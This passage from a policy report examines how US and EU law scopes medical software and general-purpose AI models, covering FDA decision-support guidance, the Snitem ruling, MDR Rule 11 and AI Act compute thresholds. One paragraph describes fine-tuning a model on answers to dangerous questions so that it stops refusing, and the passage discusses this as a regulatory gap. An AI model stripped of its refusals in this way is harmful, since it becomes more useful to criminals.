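Regulators infer the maker's intention mainly from what the maker says about the product. The EU's 1993 directive on medical devices defined "intended purpose" by the labelling, instructions and promotional material, and the AI Act's definition closely resembles it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies on similar evidence. Makers may need FDA clearance or approval before selling a device, so they have a reason to describe their software as something other than a device.

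### The American exclusion for decision support

Clinical decision support is software that helps medical staff decide what to do, for instance by warning that two drugs interact. In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed some of it from the definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) guidance lists four criteria, and a program must meet all of them:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns or signals from monitoring equipment.
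2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

The first two criteria concern the data. A single blood glucose result is medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern. The FDA concedes a continuum between the two. It counts hourly pulse and oxygen readings as a pattern, but generally not routine measurements from separate appointments. A program that reads one blood pressure measurement a day for a week falls between these examples.

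The fourth criterion resembles the state laws' influence tests but is easier to apply, because the FDA only has to determine whether the maker designed the software so that a doctor could check its advice, not how much weight a doctor gave that advice. The maker can settle the design question before the first sale.

### The narrow reading of 2022

In a 2019 draft, the FDA planned not to enforce the device rules against some decision-support software for non-serious conditions. Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* notes that the final version of September 2022 did not mention this policy. Arnold & Porter (2022) adds that the FDA dropped its leniency towards software for patients and caregivers.

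The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* guidance of 2022 also read the third criterion narrowly. Software failed it if it gave one specific answer instead of a list of options, calculated a patient's risk of a particular disease, or supported an urgent decision. The FDA's reason was automation bias. It thought doctors were more likely to defer to software when they saw a single answer or had little time.

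As a result, the guidance covered software that searches patients' records for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff. According to MedTech Dive, some developers welcomed the clarity, including Bayesian Health, which makes such software.

Under the same reading, a program that recommended one drug was a device, but one that ranked three drugs could fall outside the definition, even if doctors almost always chose the first. A vendor could therefore sometimes avoid regulation by displaying a second option that no doctor would choose.

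The Clinical Decision Support Coalition, whose members include software developers, health care providers and patient groups, petitioned the FDA in February 2023 to withdraw the guidance. Fox, in *CDS Coalition requests FDA rescind final decision support guidance*, reports that its main arguments were that the FDA had disregarded the plain words of the statute, had not given the public a proper chance to comment, and had no evidence of a public health problem. It wanted the FDA to accept that software could recommend a single diagnosis or treatment and still be excluded.

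The coalition had the better reading of the third criterion, which contains nothing about the number of options or the urgency of the decision. A doctor can review and reject a single recommendation. Automation bias is a real concern, but it fits more naturally under the fourth criterion, which is about reliance. The coalition's argument about public health was weaker, because a lack of recorded harm could mean either that the software was safe or that nobody had traced harm to it.

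An association of companies that make electronic health records also objected, pointing out that hospitals often write their own alerts, so it was unclear who had to comply. Barbara Evans, a law professor, filed a second petition based on the First Amendment, according to BioWorld's *FDA's guidance for clinical decision support draws second request for withdrawal*. Bill Cassidy, the senior Republican on the Senate HELP Committee, asked in a letter on the committee's website (2024) what evidence of automation bias the FDA had reviewed and why it had not made a formal rule. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that Cassidy chaired the committee by the time the FDA changed course.

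### The reversal of January 2026

The FDA replaced its guidance on clinical decision support software on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a small correction later that month. The four statutory criteria did not change, as an FDA official confirmed in a town hall that March (*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026), but the results for several tools did.

| What the software gives a doctor | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
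|---|---|---|
| A ranked list of treatments | Not a device | Not a device |
| A patient's long-term risk of heart disease | Device | Device, but the FDA does not enforce the rules |
| One recommended antibiotic | Device | Device, but the FDA does not enforce the rules if only one option is appropriate |
| A patient's risk of a heart attack in the next 24 hours | Device | Device |
| A sepsis alarm | Device | Device |

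The table assumes that each tool meets the other criteria unless its urgency prevents that.

The heart-disease score is the clearest example of the change. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA said that every risk score for a specific disease was a specific diagnostic output and therefore failed the third criterion. The 2026 guidance omits that statement. A program that predicts cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test is now a device that the FDA has chosen not to regulate.

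If the same program predicts events in the next 24 hours, the FDA still regulates it, because the doctor may not have time to review the reasons. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) object in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that developers cannot tell what longer period would be acceptable. The official at the town hall made the boundary less clear by adding that some 24-hour predictions could meet the fourth criterion. The sepsis alarm remains a device for a similar reason. The FDA previously relied only on the third criterion for it and now also cites the fourth.

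The guidance also appears to reverse an example about chemotherapy. In 2022 a program was a device if it used a patient's diagnosis and biopsy to identify a specific approved drug. In 2026 a program is not a device if it uses the same information to identify that the patient belongs to the group for which the FDA approved a drug, as long as the doctor can review the basis for its output. A doctor might see the same drug's name on the screen in both cases, though the FDA could say that the program in the 2026 example only matches a patient to a drug's label.

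The FDA did not adopt the coalition's reading of the statute for single recommendations. It still says that software offering only one recommendation fails the third criterion, but it promises not to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Gonzalez and Newberger find it unclear why the FDA did not reinterpret the criterion instead. Developers get the same result for now as they would from a reinterpretation, but the FDA can withdraw its promise more easily than it could reverse an interpretation of the law.

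The promise also creates a new dispute over when only one option is appropriate. The FDA gives the example of a program that recommends an antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Doctors can often choose among several suitable antibiotics. A developer could argue that the program names only one because the others are worse for the patient, but a regulator might want to test that judgement.

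The FDA issued the 2026 guidance without asking for public comment, although critics of the 2022 version had complained about a lack of consultation. The revision favoured developers. Gonzalez and Newberger, lawyers who think the FDA had been too cautious about low-risk software, still worry that risk scores could harm patients if they are not properly validated.

Large language models can also qualify for the exclusion if they let a doctor review the basis for a recommendation, according to the official at the town hall. In one example from the guidance, a program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, and its maker discloses that it trained the program on 100,000 cases. The program is still a device because the doctor cannot see which information it used from the patient's records or which variables mattered most. A language model that cites the relevant guideline and the patient's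 matching test results would be more likely to qualify, since a doctor can check those without knowing how the model works.

### The Snitem ruling

The EU's leading case on medical software began after France introduced a requirement in 2014 that software that helps doctors prescribe drugs have a national certificate. The trade association Snitem and the manufacturer Philips France argued that some of this software already counted as a medical device. If so, its makers could sell it throughout the EU with a CE mark, and France could not demand a second certificate.

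The Court of Justice agreed with the companies on the main point in its *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017). Software is a device only if its manufacturer intends it for a "specifically medical" purpose; use in a medical setting is not enough. Software has such a purpose if it compares a patient's data with the drug a doctor plans to prescribe, to detect interactions or excessive doses. It does not if it only stores records, names a drug's generic version or displays the warnings from the drug's leaflet. It made no difference that the software affected the patient's body only through the doctor's decision.

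The United States treats a very similar tool differently. The FDA does not classify patient-specific warnings about drug interactions as a device function if a doctor can review the basis for them. The tool's intended use would make it a device in both places, but Congress added an exclusion to US law.

The Court of Justice also held that only the medical modules of a larger program need a CE mark, and that the manufacturer must identify the boundaries between modules. This gives manufacturers more freedom than the Commission's draft approach to connected modules under the AI Act.

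### Rule 11 and the attempt to soften it

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which replaced the directive in 2021, made it more expensive to market software as a medical device. It divides devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Manufacturers certify class I software themselves but need an independent assessor, called a notified body, for the higher classes. Rule 11 puts software in at least class IIa if it provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment, as the prescription software in Snitem does. The added expense gives small developers more reason to argue that their products are not devices. The class also matters under the AI Act, which can treat AI in a device as high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment.

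In December 2025 the Commission proposed a new Rule 11. An official said the aim was to match software's class to its clinical risk, according to RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals. In *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025), Baker McKenzie expects the changes to put some software in a lower class, which would remove the need for a notified body.

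The proposed wording may not achieve this. It puts software in class I by default, with exceptions for software intended for a disease or condition in a critical situation (class III), a serious one (IIb) or a non-serious one (IIa). COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026), an industry association paper, objects that these exceptions leave nothing in class I. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* also concludes that almost all medical software would stay in class IIa or above. The drafters probably meant to leave some software for minor conditions in class I, since the wording treats software that merely "informs" treatment more leniently in serious situations. But the exception for non-serious situations doesn't treat such software differently.

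COCIR also objects to the distinction between software that "informs" a doctor's management of a patient and software that "drives" it. Since the class depends on intended purpose, a manufacturer could get a lower class by writing "informs" in its documents. COCIR would instead base the class on whether a health care professional oversees the output. Software for a critical condition would be in class III without oversight and class IIa with it.

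This would be easier to check because an authority can ask whether a professional reviews the output before anyone acts on it. But COCIR's text also depends on how the output "is intended to be used", so a manufacturer could write oversight into its instructions as easily as it could write "informs". The doctors who buy the software would then determine whether the oversight actually happened.

Neither version was law when the Council reported on its progress in June 2026. The European Parliament's health committee has approved revisions that largely keep the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.

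### Chatbots that disclaim medical use

A chat assistant can tell someone what their symptoms might mean even when its provider says it is not for medical use. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, for example, the company said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

The American exclusion for decision support covers only recommendations to health professionals. The FDA's 2026 guidance states that software which gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. Read literally, the guidance includes a chatbot that tells a user which painkiller to take. The provider has to argue that it does not intend the chatbot for medical recommendations, or that another FDA policy protects it.

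The FDA has changed its position on a similar argument about wearable devices. WHOOP presented its wearable's blood pressure estimates as a wellness feature. In a 2025 warning letter, the FDA replied that estimating blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, and that the wellness label therefore did not stop the product from being a medical device. Gonzalez and Newberger thought the FDA had invented this test. In January 2026 the FDA revised its wellness guidance to allow such estimates if the maker intends them solely for wellness and meets several other conditions.

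A wellness label that failed in 2025 could therefore succeed in 2026, but only if the product has no "claims, functionality, or outputs" that prompt specific clinical action. The revised passage concerns products with sensors, so a chatbot provider can use it only as an analogy. If the FDA applied the same condition to chatbots, one that explained what blood pressure is would probably pass, but one that told a user to double a dose would fail regardless of its disclaimer.

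Some American states have approached the problem through the rules for health professions. An Illinois law passed in August 2025 prohibits companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. The law exempts self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy, so how a company describes its product still matters.

Disclaimers have a stronger basis in EU device law. The legislature stated in 2007, and the Court of Justice repeated in Snitem, that general-purpose software is not a medical device merely because people use it in health care. An assistant that checks a user's list of medicines for interactions may do almost exactly what the prescription software in Snitem did, but it is a device only if its provider intended that use. Device law has no equivalent of the Commission's draft presumption under the AI Act that an assistant sold for any task is also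 intended for high-risk tasks.

As under the AI Act, though, a disclaimer would probably not protect a provider that advertised its assistant for checking drug interactions.

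## What counts as a general-purpose AI model in the EU

The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, such as the language models that run ChatGPT. Whether the chapter applies depends on what a model can do, not on what its provider intends, so disputes over scope are about how many things the model can do and how well. This differs from medical device law, where a provider can often keep a chat assistant out of scope by not intending it for medical use.

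The EU regulates these models because other companies build products on them. A vendor that builds hiring software on another company's language model can't explain the model's weaknesses to an authority unless the model's provider has explained them to the vendor. The provider must document how it trained and tested the model, give product makers the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties but must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary. Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training compute exceeds a much higher threshold.

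The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose AI models. The Council's 2022 position covered general-purpose systems only if they might be used for high-risk purposes. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the Parliament proposed duties for the models themselves. France, Germany and Italy preferred codes of conduct. The negotiators agreed on binding duties in December 2023 and let providers use a code of practice to show compliance.

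### A definition without units

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", is capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be built into a variety of products. It excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

The definition doesn't specify how to count tasks, how many make a wide range, or how well a model must perform them. A model that translates between any two of 200 languages performs one task if all translation counts as a single task, or 39,800 if each direction between each pair counts separately.

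The Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, began studying the chapter's technical terms only after the negotiators had agreed on them. It later commissioned outside experts to find ways to measure them. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposed testing four broad abilities: searching for information, understanding and expressing ideas, learning and abstraction, and reasoning. A model's score for each ability is the difficulty level at which it succeeds half the time.

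The study applied this test to 15 language models, and the results depended heavily on the minimum score. Eight models qualified with an average of at least 3.5, four with 4.0 and one with 4.5. The study found that 4.0 fitted people's intuitions about which models are general-purpose and gave OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example, but GPT-4o averaged 3.90 in the study's results, so it would have narrowly failed. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 2.30, although it ran the free version of ChatGPT in 2023. Since the test excludes the model behind the best-known general-purpose product of its time, it measures how good a model is more than how general it is.

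### The line at 10^23 operations

The Commission chose something easier to check. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July 2025, set an "indicative criterion" with two parts:

- Training the model took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that a computer performs.
- The model can generate language, as text or speech, or can generate images or video from text.

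The second part reflects the Commission's view that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason more than any other type of output does. The Commission included image and video generators because people can use them to make a wide range of things.

The first part comes from the Act's preamble, which suggests that a model is general if it has at least a billion parameters and its developer trained it on "a large amount of data". Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. The preamble does not specify how much data is large, so the Commission combined model size and data into one figure, using a common estimate for language models:

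training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, about two to process the token and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with one billion parameters therefore reaches the threshold of 10^23 operations after about 17 trillion tokens (10^23 ÷ (6 × 10^9)), and a model with ten billion parameters reaches it after about 1.7 trillion.

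The formula works for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, so multiplying by the total would overstate their compute. A provider can instead multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The last figure is often a guess. In one of the Commission's examples, an image generator took 200,000 chip-hours to train. If the chips ran at 50% of their peak speed, training took 1.08 × 10^23 operations, which is above the threshold. At 46%, the total falls to 0.99 × 10^23, which is below it. The Commission assumed 56% for this model in its April draft and 50% in July.

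Providers may use any method they believe is accurate to within 30%, so two honest providers of identical models could reach different answers near the threshold. Authorities would also find it hard to check a provider's figure. A study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* discusses the difficulty of verifying training runs, including undeclared ones.

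### Exceptions in both directions

A model that meets the criterion must still meet the definition. The European Commission accepts that a model can exceed the training compute threshold and still be too narrow to count as general-purpose. Its examples each took 10^24 operations to train. A chess model and a weather model fail the second part of the criterion because they generate neither language nor pictures from text. A model that transcribes speech meets both parts, since it produces text, but it is not general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. The same applies to models that only read text aloud or write songs.

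These cases are easy because nobody would ask a transcription model for legal advice, but models built for a profession are harder to classify. The European Commission said in an earlier set of answers, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), that a model can be general even if its developer modified it to be particularly good at one task. A language model specialised in medicine can usually still write a poem or a contract. To show that the model isn't general-purpose, its provider would have to argue that it does those things incompetently, which would raise the question the criterion was meant to avoid.

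The position of coding models has changed. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, issued a consultation draft in April 2025, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*. It gave a model trained only on code as an example of one that could fall outside the definition because it "can only competently perform a narrow set of tasks". The final guidelines drop the example and count code as text. A provider could still claim that coding is a single task, but the claim looks weak because code can run a website, analyse a clinical trial or control a robot.

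A model below the compute threshold can also be general-purpose if, "exceptionally", it performs a wide range of tasks well. The Commission gives no example, but a language model on its list of reference models is a plausible candidate. That model has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which took 7.5 × 10^22 operations, below the threshold. Another model has only 600 million parameters but is above the threshold, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10^23 operations. The preamble's benchmark of a billion parameters favours the opposite classification, since the first model has well over a billion and the second has fewer. An authority that wanted to regulate the first model could cite the preamble, and the model's provider could cite the Commission's threshold.

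Small models are also becoming more capable. In Burden and colleagues' tests, a three-billion-parameter model from Meta scored 2.35, slightly higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo. If models below the threshold become able to do what larger ones did a few years earlier, general-purpose models below it will no longer be exceptions. The Commission has said it may change the threshold or use benchmarks in future.

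It is unclear who has to prove an exception. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the April draft and the July text, points out that the draft created a presumption that a provider could rebut, whereas the July text calls the threshold only indicative. The Commission states that a provider must produce the evidence to rebut the separate presumption of systemic risk, but it does not say the same about the basic definition. A provider could therefore argue that the authority has to show that the model is general-purpose.

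### From 10^22 to 10^23

The April draft set the threshold at 10^22 operations, a tenth of the final figure. A model with a billion parameters would reach that threshold after training on only about 1.7 trillion tokens. The AI Office based the draft threshold on four models with roughly one to four billion parameters, whose training had taken between 3 × 10^21 and 1.2 × 10^23 operations.

The public consultation ran from 22 April to 22 May 2025. The European Commission then dropped two of the four reference models and added six others. It explained in a footnote that academic groups and non-profits had trained several of the earlier examples purely for research, so those examples did not represent the models the Act should cover. Only one of the eight models on the new list falls below 10^23. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the increase in the threshold followed the consultation,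 but the Commission did not attribute it to any particular response.

The reason in the footnote is only partly convincing. The Commission wanted to know how much training makes a model general, and that doesn't depend on whether a university or a company paid for the training. A start-up that sold an exact copy of one of the discarded research models would now be below the threshold. The higher figure is easier to defend on the basis of what such models can do. A one-billion-parameter model from Meta scored 1.61 in Burden and colleagues' tests, far below GPT-3.5 Turbo, and few people would call it competent at a wide range of tasks.

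The outside experts also commented on the guidelines before publication. Their main proposal was to test what models can do, but the Commission kept compute as its measure because it wanted a test that small companies could apply easily. The Joint Research Centre (2025) released the studies on 14 October, almost three months after the guidelines.

The change favoured providers of small models. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) concluded that fewer models would be presumed to qualify than companies had expected. According to The Stack, a technology news site, the research group Epoch AI had still identified at least 201 models above the new threshold by July 2025, and another 126 that might be above it.

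The draft presumed that models were general-purpose if they generated text or images, but not if they generated only speech. The final criterion includes speech, but the only image generation it mentions is from text. The Commission does not apply that limit consistently. In one of its examples, a model that only increases the resolution of images meets the criterion, and the Commission excludes it only because its task is too narrow.

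### When a modifier becomes the provider

Most European companies fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on their own data, rather than train one from scratch. Under the Act, fine-tuning can create a new model, but the Act does not specify when it does.

The European Commission treats anyone who modifies a general-purpose AI model as the provider of a new model if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

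Suppose a developer trained a model with eight billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7.2 × 10^23 operations. An insurer then fine-tunes the whole model on one billion tokens of its own documents. This takes 6 × 8 billion × 1 billion, or 4.8 × 10^19 operations, about one fifteen-thousandth of the original amount. To become a provider, the insurer would have to use more than a third of the original amount, or 2.4 × 10^23 operations, which would mean training on more than five trillion tokens.

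The number of parameters cancels out of this comparison, so the rule treats large and small models alike. The April draft instead used a fixed amount, one third of its 10^22 threshold, which would have been much easier to reach with a large model. The final guidelines keep fixed amounts only for a modifier who does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it.

| Rule applied to the eight-billion-parameter model | Compute limit for the modification | Tokens needed to reach it |
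|---|---|---|
| April draft | 3.3 × 10^21 | About 70 billion |
| Final text, if the modifier doesn't know the original compute | 3.3 × 10^22 | About 700 billion |
| Final text, if the modifier knows it | 2.4 × 10^23 | 5 trillion |

A modifier who doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model therefore faces a stricter limit, even though the original developer decides whether to publish that figure. In this example, a company that trained the model on another trillion tokens would become a provider only if it didn't know the figure.

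A modifier that becomes a provider normally has to document only its own changes and data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the duties that apply to such models. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach the limit. A spokesperson said companies making small changes should not be "unduly burdened", The Stack reported.

The main objection is that fine-tuning can change a model greatly with little compute. Someone could train the same model on five million tokens of answers to dangerous questions, so that it stops refusing to answer such questions. This would take about one three-millionth of the original compute. The model would contain roughly the same knowledge as before, but it would be much more useful to a criminal.

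The Commission's general test mentions systemic risk, and the one-third figure is only indicative, so an authority could in principle treat this person as a provider. But the Commission describes no such case, although it lists many exceptions to the 10^23 threshold. The Commission has a better answer for models with systemic risk, because their original provider must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. It considers that this provider cannot reasonably foresee the effects of very large modifications, which suggests that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones. That answer does not extend to models without systemic risk, whose providers have no duty under this chapter to assess risks.

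Measuring the change directly would be difficult too. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) found no objective point at which an altered model becomes a distinct one, and treated compute as one possible proxy for changes in behaviour. They preferred to compare the two models' scores on the same four broad abilities. But this would miss the dangerous fine-tuning as well, since a model that has only stopped refusing requests would score about the same. They also considered comparing the models' answers to individual questions, which could detect the change if somebody chose the right questions. They suggested adding a measure of a model's tendencies, but left it for future work.

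### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. It can now demand information, test models, order a provider to withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

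The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the lawyer Andreas Mätzler writes that the Office expects providers to have already checked whether their models meet the criteria for general-purpose AI and systemic risk. His firm represents such providers and had found the Office "very cooperative" until then. The Office has also opened channels for whistleblowers, complaints and companies that build on other providers' models. It could learn of disputed classifications through these channels, since a company that receives no documentation from its supplier has a reason to complain.

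No authority or court appears to have ruled publicly on whether a particular model is general-purpose. The guidelines do not bind providers, so a provider that disagrees with the Commission's reading could challenge a decision before the EU courts.

### A hiring tool built on someone else's model

Suppose the vendor of the hiring tool fine-tunes an open-source language model on a billion tokens of past applications. The fine-tuning is far below the one-third limit, so the vendor does not become the provider of a general-purpose model. The vendor is still the provider of a high-risk system, because that classification depends on what the tool is for. Under the open-source exemption, the model's developer may not have to give the vendor any documentation, and the vendor must then complete its conformity assessment with whatever information is public.

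The vendor's position is worse if it obtained the model outside the EU and the developer had clearly excluded use in the EU. The European Commission would treat the vendor as the provider of the whole model once it sold the tool in the EU, so the vendor would have to summarise training data it has probably never seen.

An employer that trains its own general-purpose model cannot avoid the chapter by keeping the model in-house. The Commission regards a model as placed on the market if a company uses it internally in ways that affect people's rights, and using it to reject job applicants very probably affects theirs.

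## Compute thresholds as an alternative

Compute thresholds determine which models a law covers by how much computation was used to train them, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A vendor can't change that amount by rewriting a brochure, as it can with a hiring tool's stated purpose. Compute thresholds avoid most disputes about purpose and influence, but people still disagree about which operations to count and how high to set the threshold.

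### The case for counting operations

The Commission's science service asked outside experts to study the EU's threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) found that compute has several advantages for regulators. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and a developer can estimate how much compute it will use before training starts, when there is no model to test. Outsiders, such as the company that rents out the chips, can potentially check the figure without seeing the model's design. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold mostly affects companies that can afford to comply. The study concluded that compute is an imperfect measure, but the best one available before a model's release.

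A threshold also treats two identical models alike, whatever disclaimers their providers write.

A compute threshold can't replace a list of uses. A vendor could fit a logistic regression to the records of 100,000 past applicants, with 50 facts about each, using a few billion operations. That is less than a thousand-trillionth of the EU's threshold for the most powerful models, yet using the result to screen applicants can still lead to unfair rejections. Compute thresholds are better suited to dangers that come from a model's general power, such as its ability to help with cyberattacks.

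### The main thresholds

| Law | Threshold | Revenue condition | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Above $500 million for the heaviest duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Above $500 million | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

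According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the EU's AI Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

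President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the order also covered companies hosting very large computing clusters. The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA. That brought back a dispute over categories, because a developer could argue about whether a model's data was "primarily" biological. President Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term.

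California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its developer must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Only these large developers face the law's fines of up to $1 million per violation.

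The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models. After negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, the state replaced this test of size with California's revenue condition. Spending was the better test for catching risky models. A start-up that raises billions from investors and trains a very powerful model before it has any revenue escapes the New York law and California's heaviest duties.

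The American thresholds are also more rigid than the EU's. In California, a model counts as a frontier model if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations and not otherwise, however dangerous or weak it is. The EU's threshold creates only a presumption that a model has systemic risk. The provider can try to rebut that presumption, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold.

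### Four models against the thresholds

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations by the usual formula for dense language models (6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion). The European Commission allows a margin of error of 30% of the reported estimate, so the real amount could be between about 2.7 × 10^25 and 4.9 × 10^25. The model is above the EU's threshold even at the bottom of that range.

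*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) collects figures for this and three other well-known models. The ranges below add and subtract 30%.

| Model | Estimated training compute | Range | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.3 to 4.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1.5 to 2.7 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.7 to 4.9 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
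| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 4.6 to 8.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |

Epoch AI estimated the figures for the two GPT models, so the uncertainty may be larger than 30%. If the estimate for GPT-5 is right, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025 was not a frontier model under California's law.

Whether a model exceeds a compute threshold can depend on which parameters are counted. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives the correct figure, 3.3 × 10^24 operations, when it uses the 37 billion. Using all 671 billion gives 6.0 × 10^25, which would wrongly put the model well above the EU's threshold.

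Near the threshold, the margin of error can determine whether the presumption applies. A provider whose model really took 1.25 × 10^25 operations could honestly estimate 9.7 × 10^24 and conclude that it did not.

### Which operations count

The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training, which includes pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, according to its preamble. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. Synthetic data is training material generated by an AI model.

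In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission tells providers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and then lists exceptions.

| Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the provider throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
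| Training models whose parameters the provider merges into the new one | Training a separate model that only scores the new model's answers |
| | Failed experiments that only taught the staff something |

If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the best ten. But if a data-generation experiment fails and the provider discards all the results, the compute doesn't count. Suppose a provider generates a million solutions to math problems, finds them poor, changes the instructions and generates a million better ones. The provider can call the first million a failed experiment, while an authority can call them discarded samples from a single process.

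The exception for public data also lets providers lower their compute totals by publishing data, which then no longer counts. The Commission made the exception because it may be impossible to distinguish such data from everything else on the internet. Few companies would want to give competitors their best training data, which limits the use of this loophole.

These rules matter more as developers rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a report that generating the attempts takes about four times as much compute as learning from them. Suppose pretraining takes 8 × 10^24 operations, generating attempts takes 2.4 × 10^24, and learning from them takes 0.6 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, just above the EU's threshold, but it would be 8.6 × 10^24 if generating the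 attempts did not count. It probably does count, because the attempts are private synthetic data that improves the model.

California's law counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. It does not mention synthetic data, so a provider could calculate a lower total for the same model under California's law than under EU rules.

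A provider cannot stay below the EU's threshold by training in stages and calling each stage a new model. The Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after the start of the large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. A model can therefore cross the threshold months after release if its provider keeps training it.

Erben and colleagues expect definitions of training compute to need constant revision, because each one gives developers an incentive to design training methods that keep the official total low.

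### Checking the provider's figure

Although an authority can read a vendor's marketing materials, it cannot see how long a company ran its chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical way to verify reported compute or detect unreported training runs.

Erben and colleagues suggest making providers calculate a model's training compute twice, once from the model's size and data and once from the chips and their running time. A large difference would suggest a mistake or a false report. They also suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, and protecting employees who report violations. Cloud companies could identify customers who rent very large amounts of computing power, but it is unclear whether the AI Act allows the authorities to demand this.

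Civil society groups raised the same problem in a November 2026 letter to EU leaders, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). They argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and test results.

A false compute figure is easier to disprove than a false account of how recruiters weigh a score, because there are records of the chips, electricity use and cloud contracts, but often none of a recruiter's reasoning.

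### Models trained on other models' outputs

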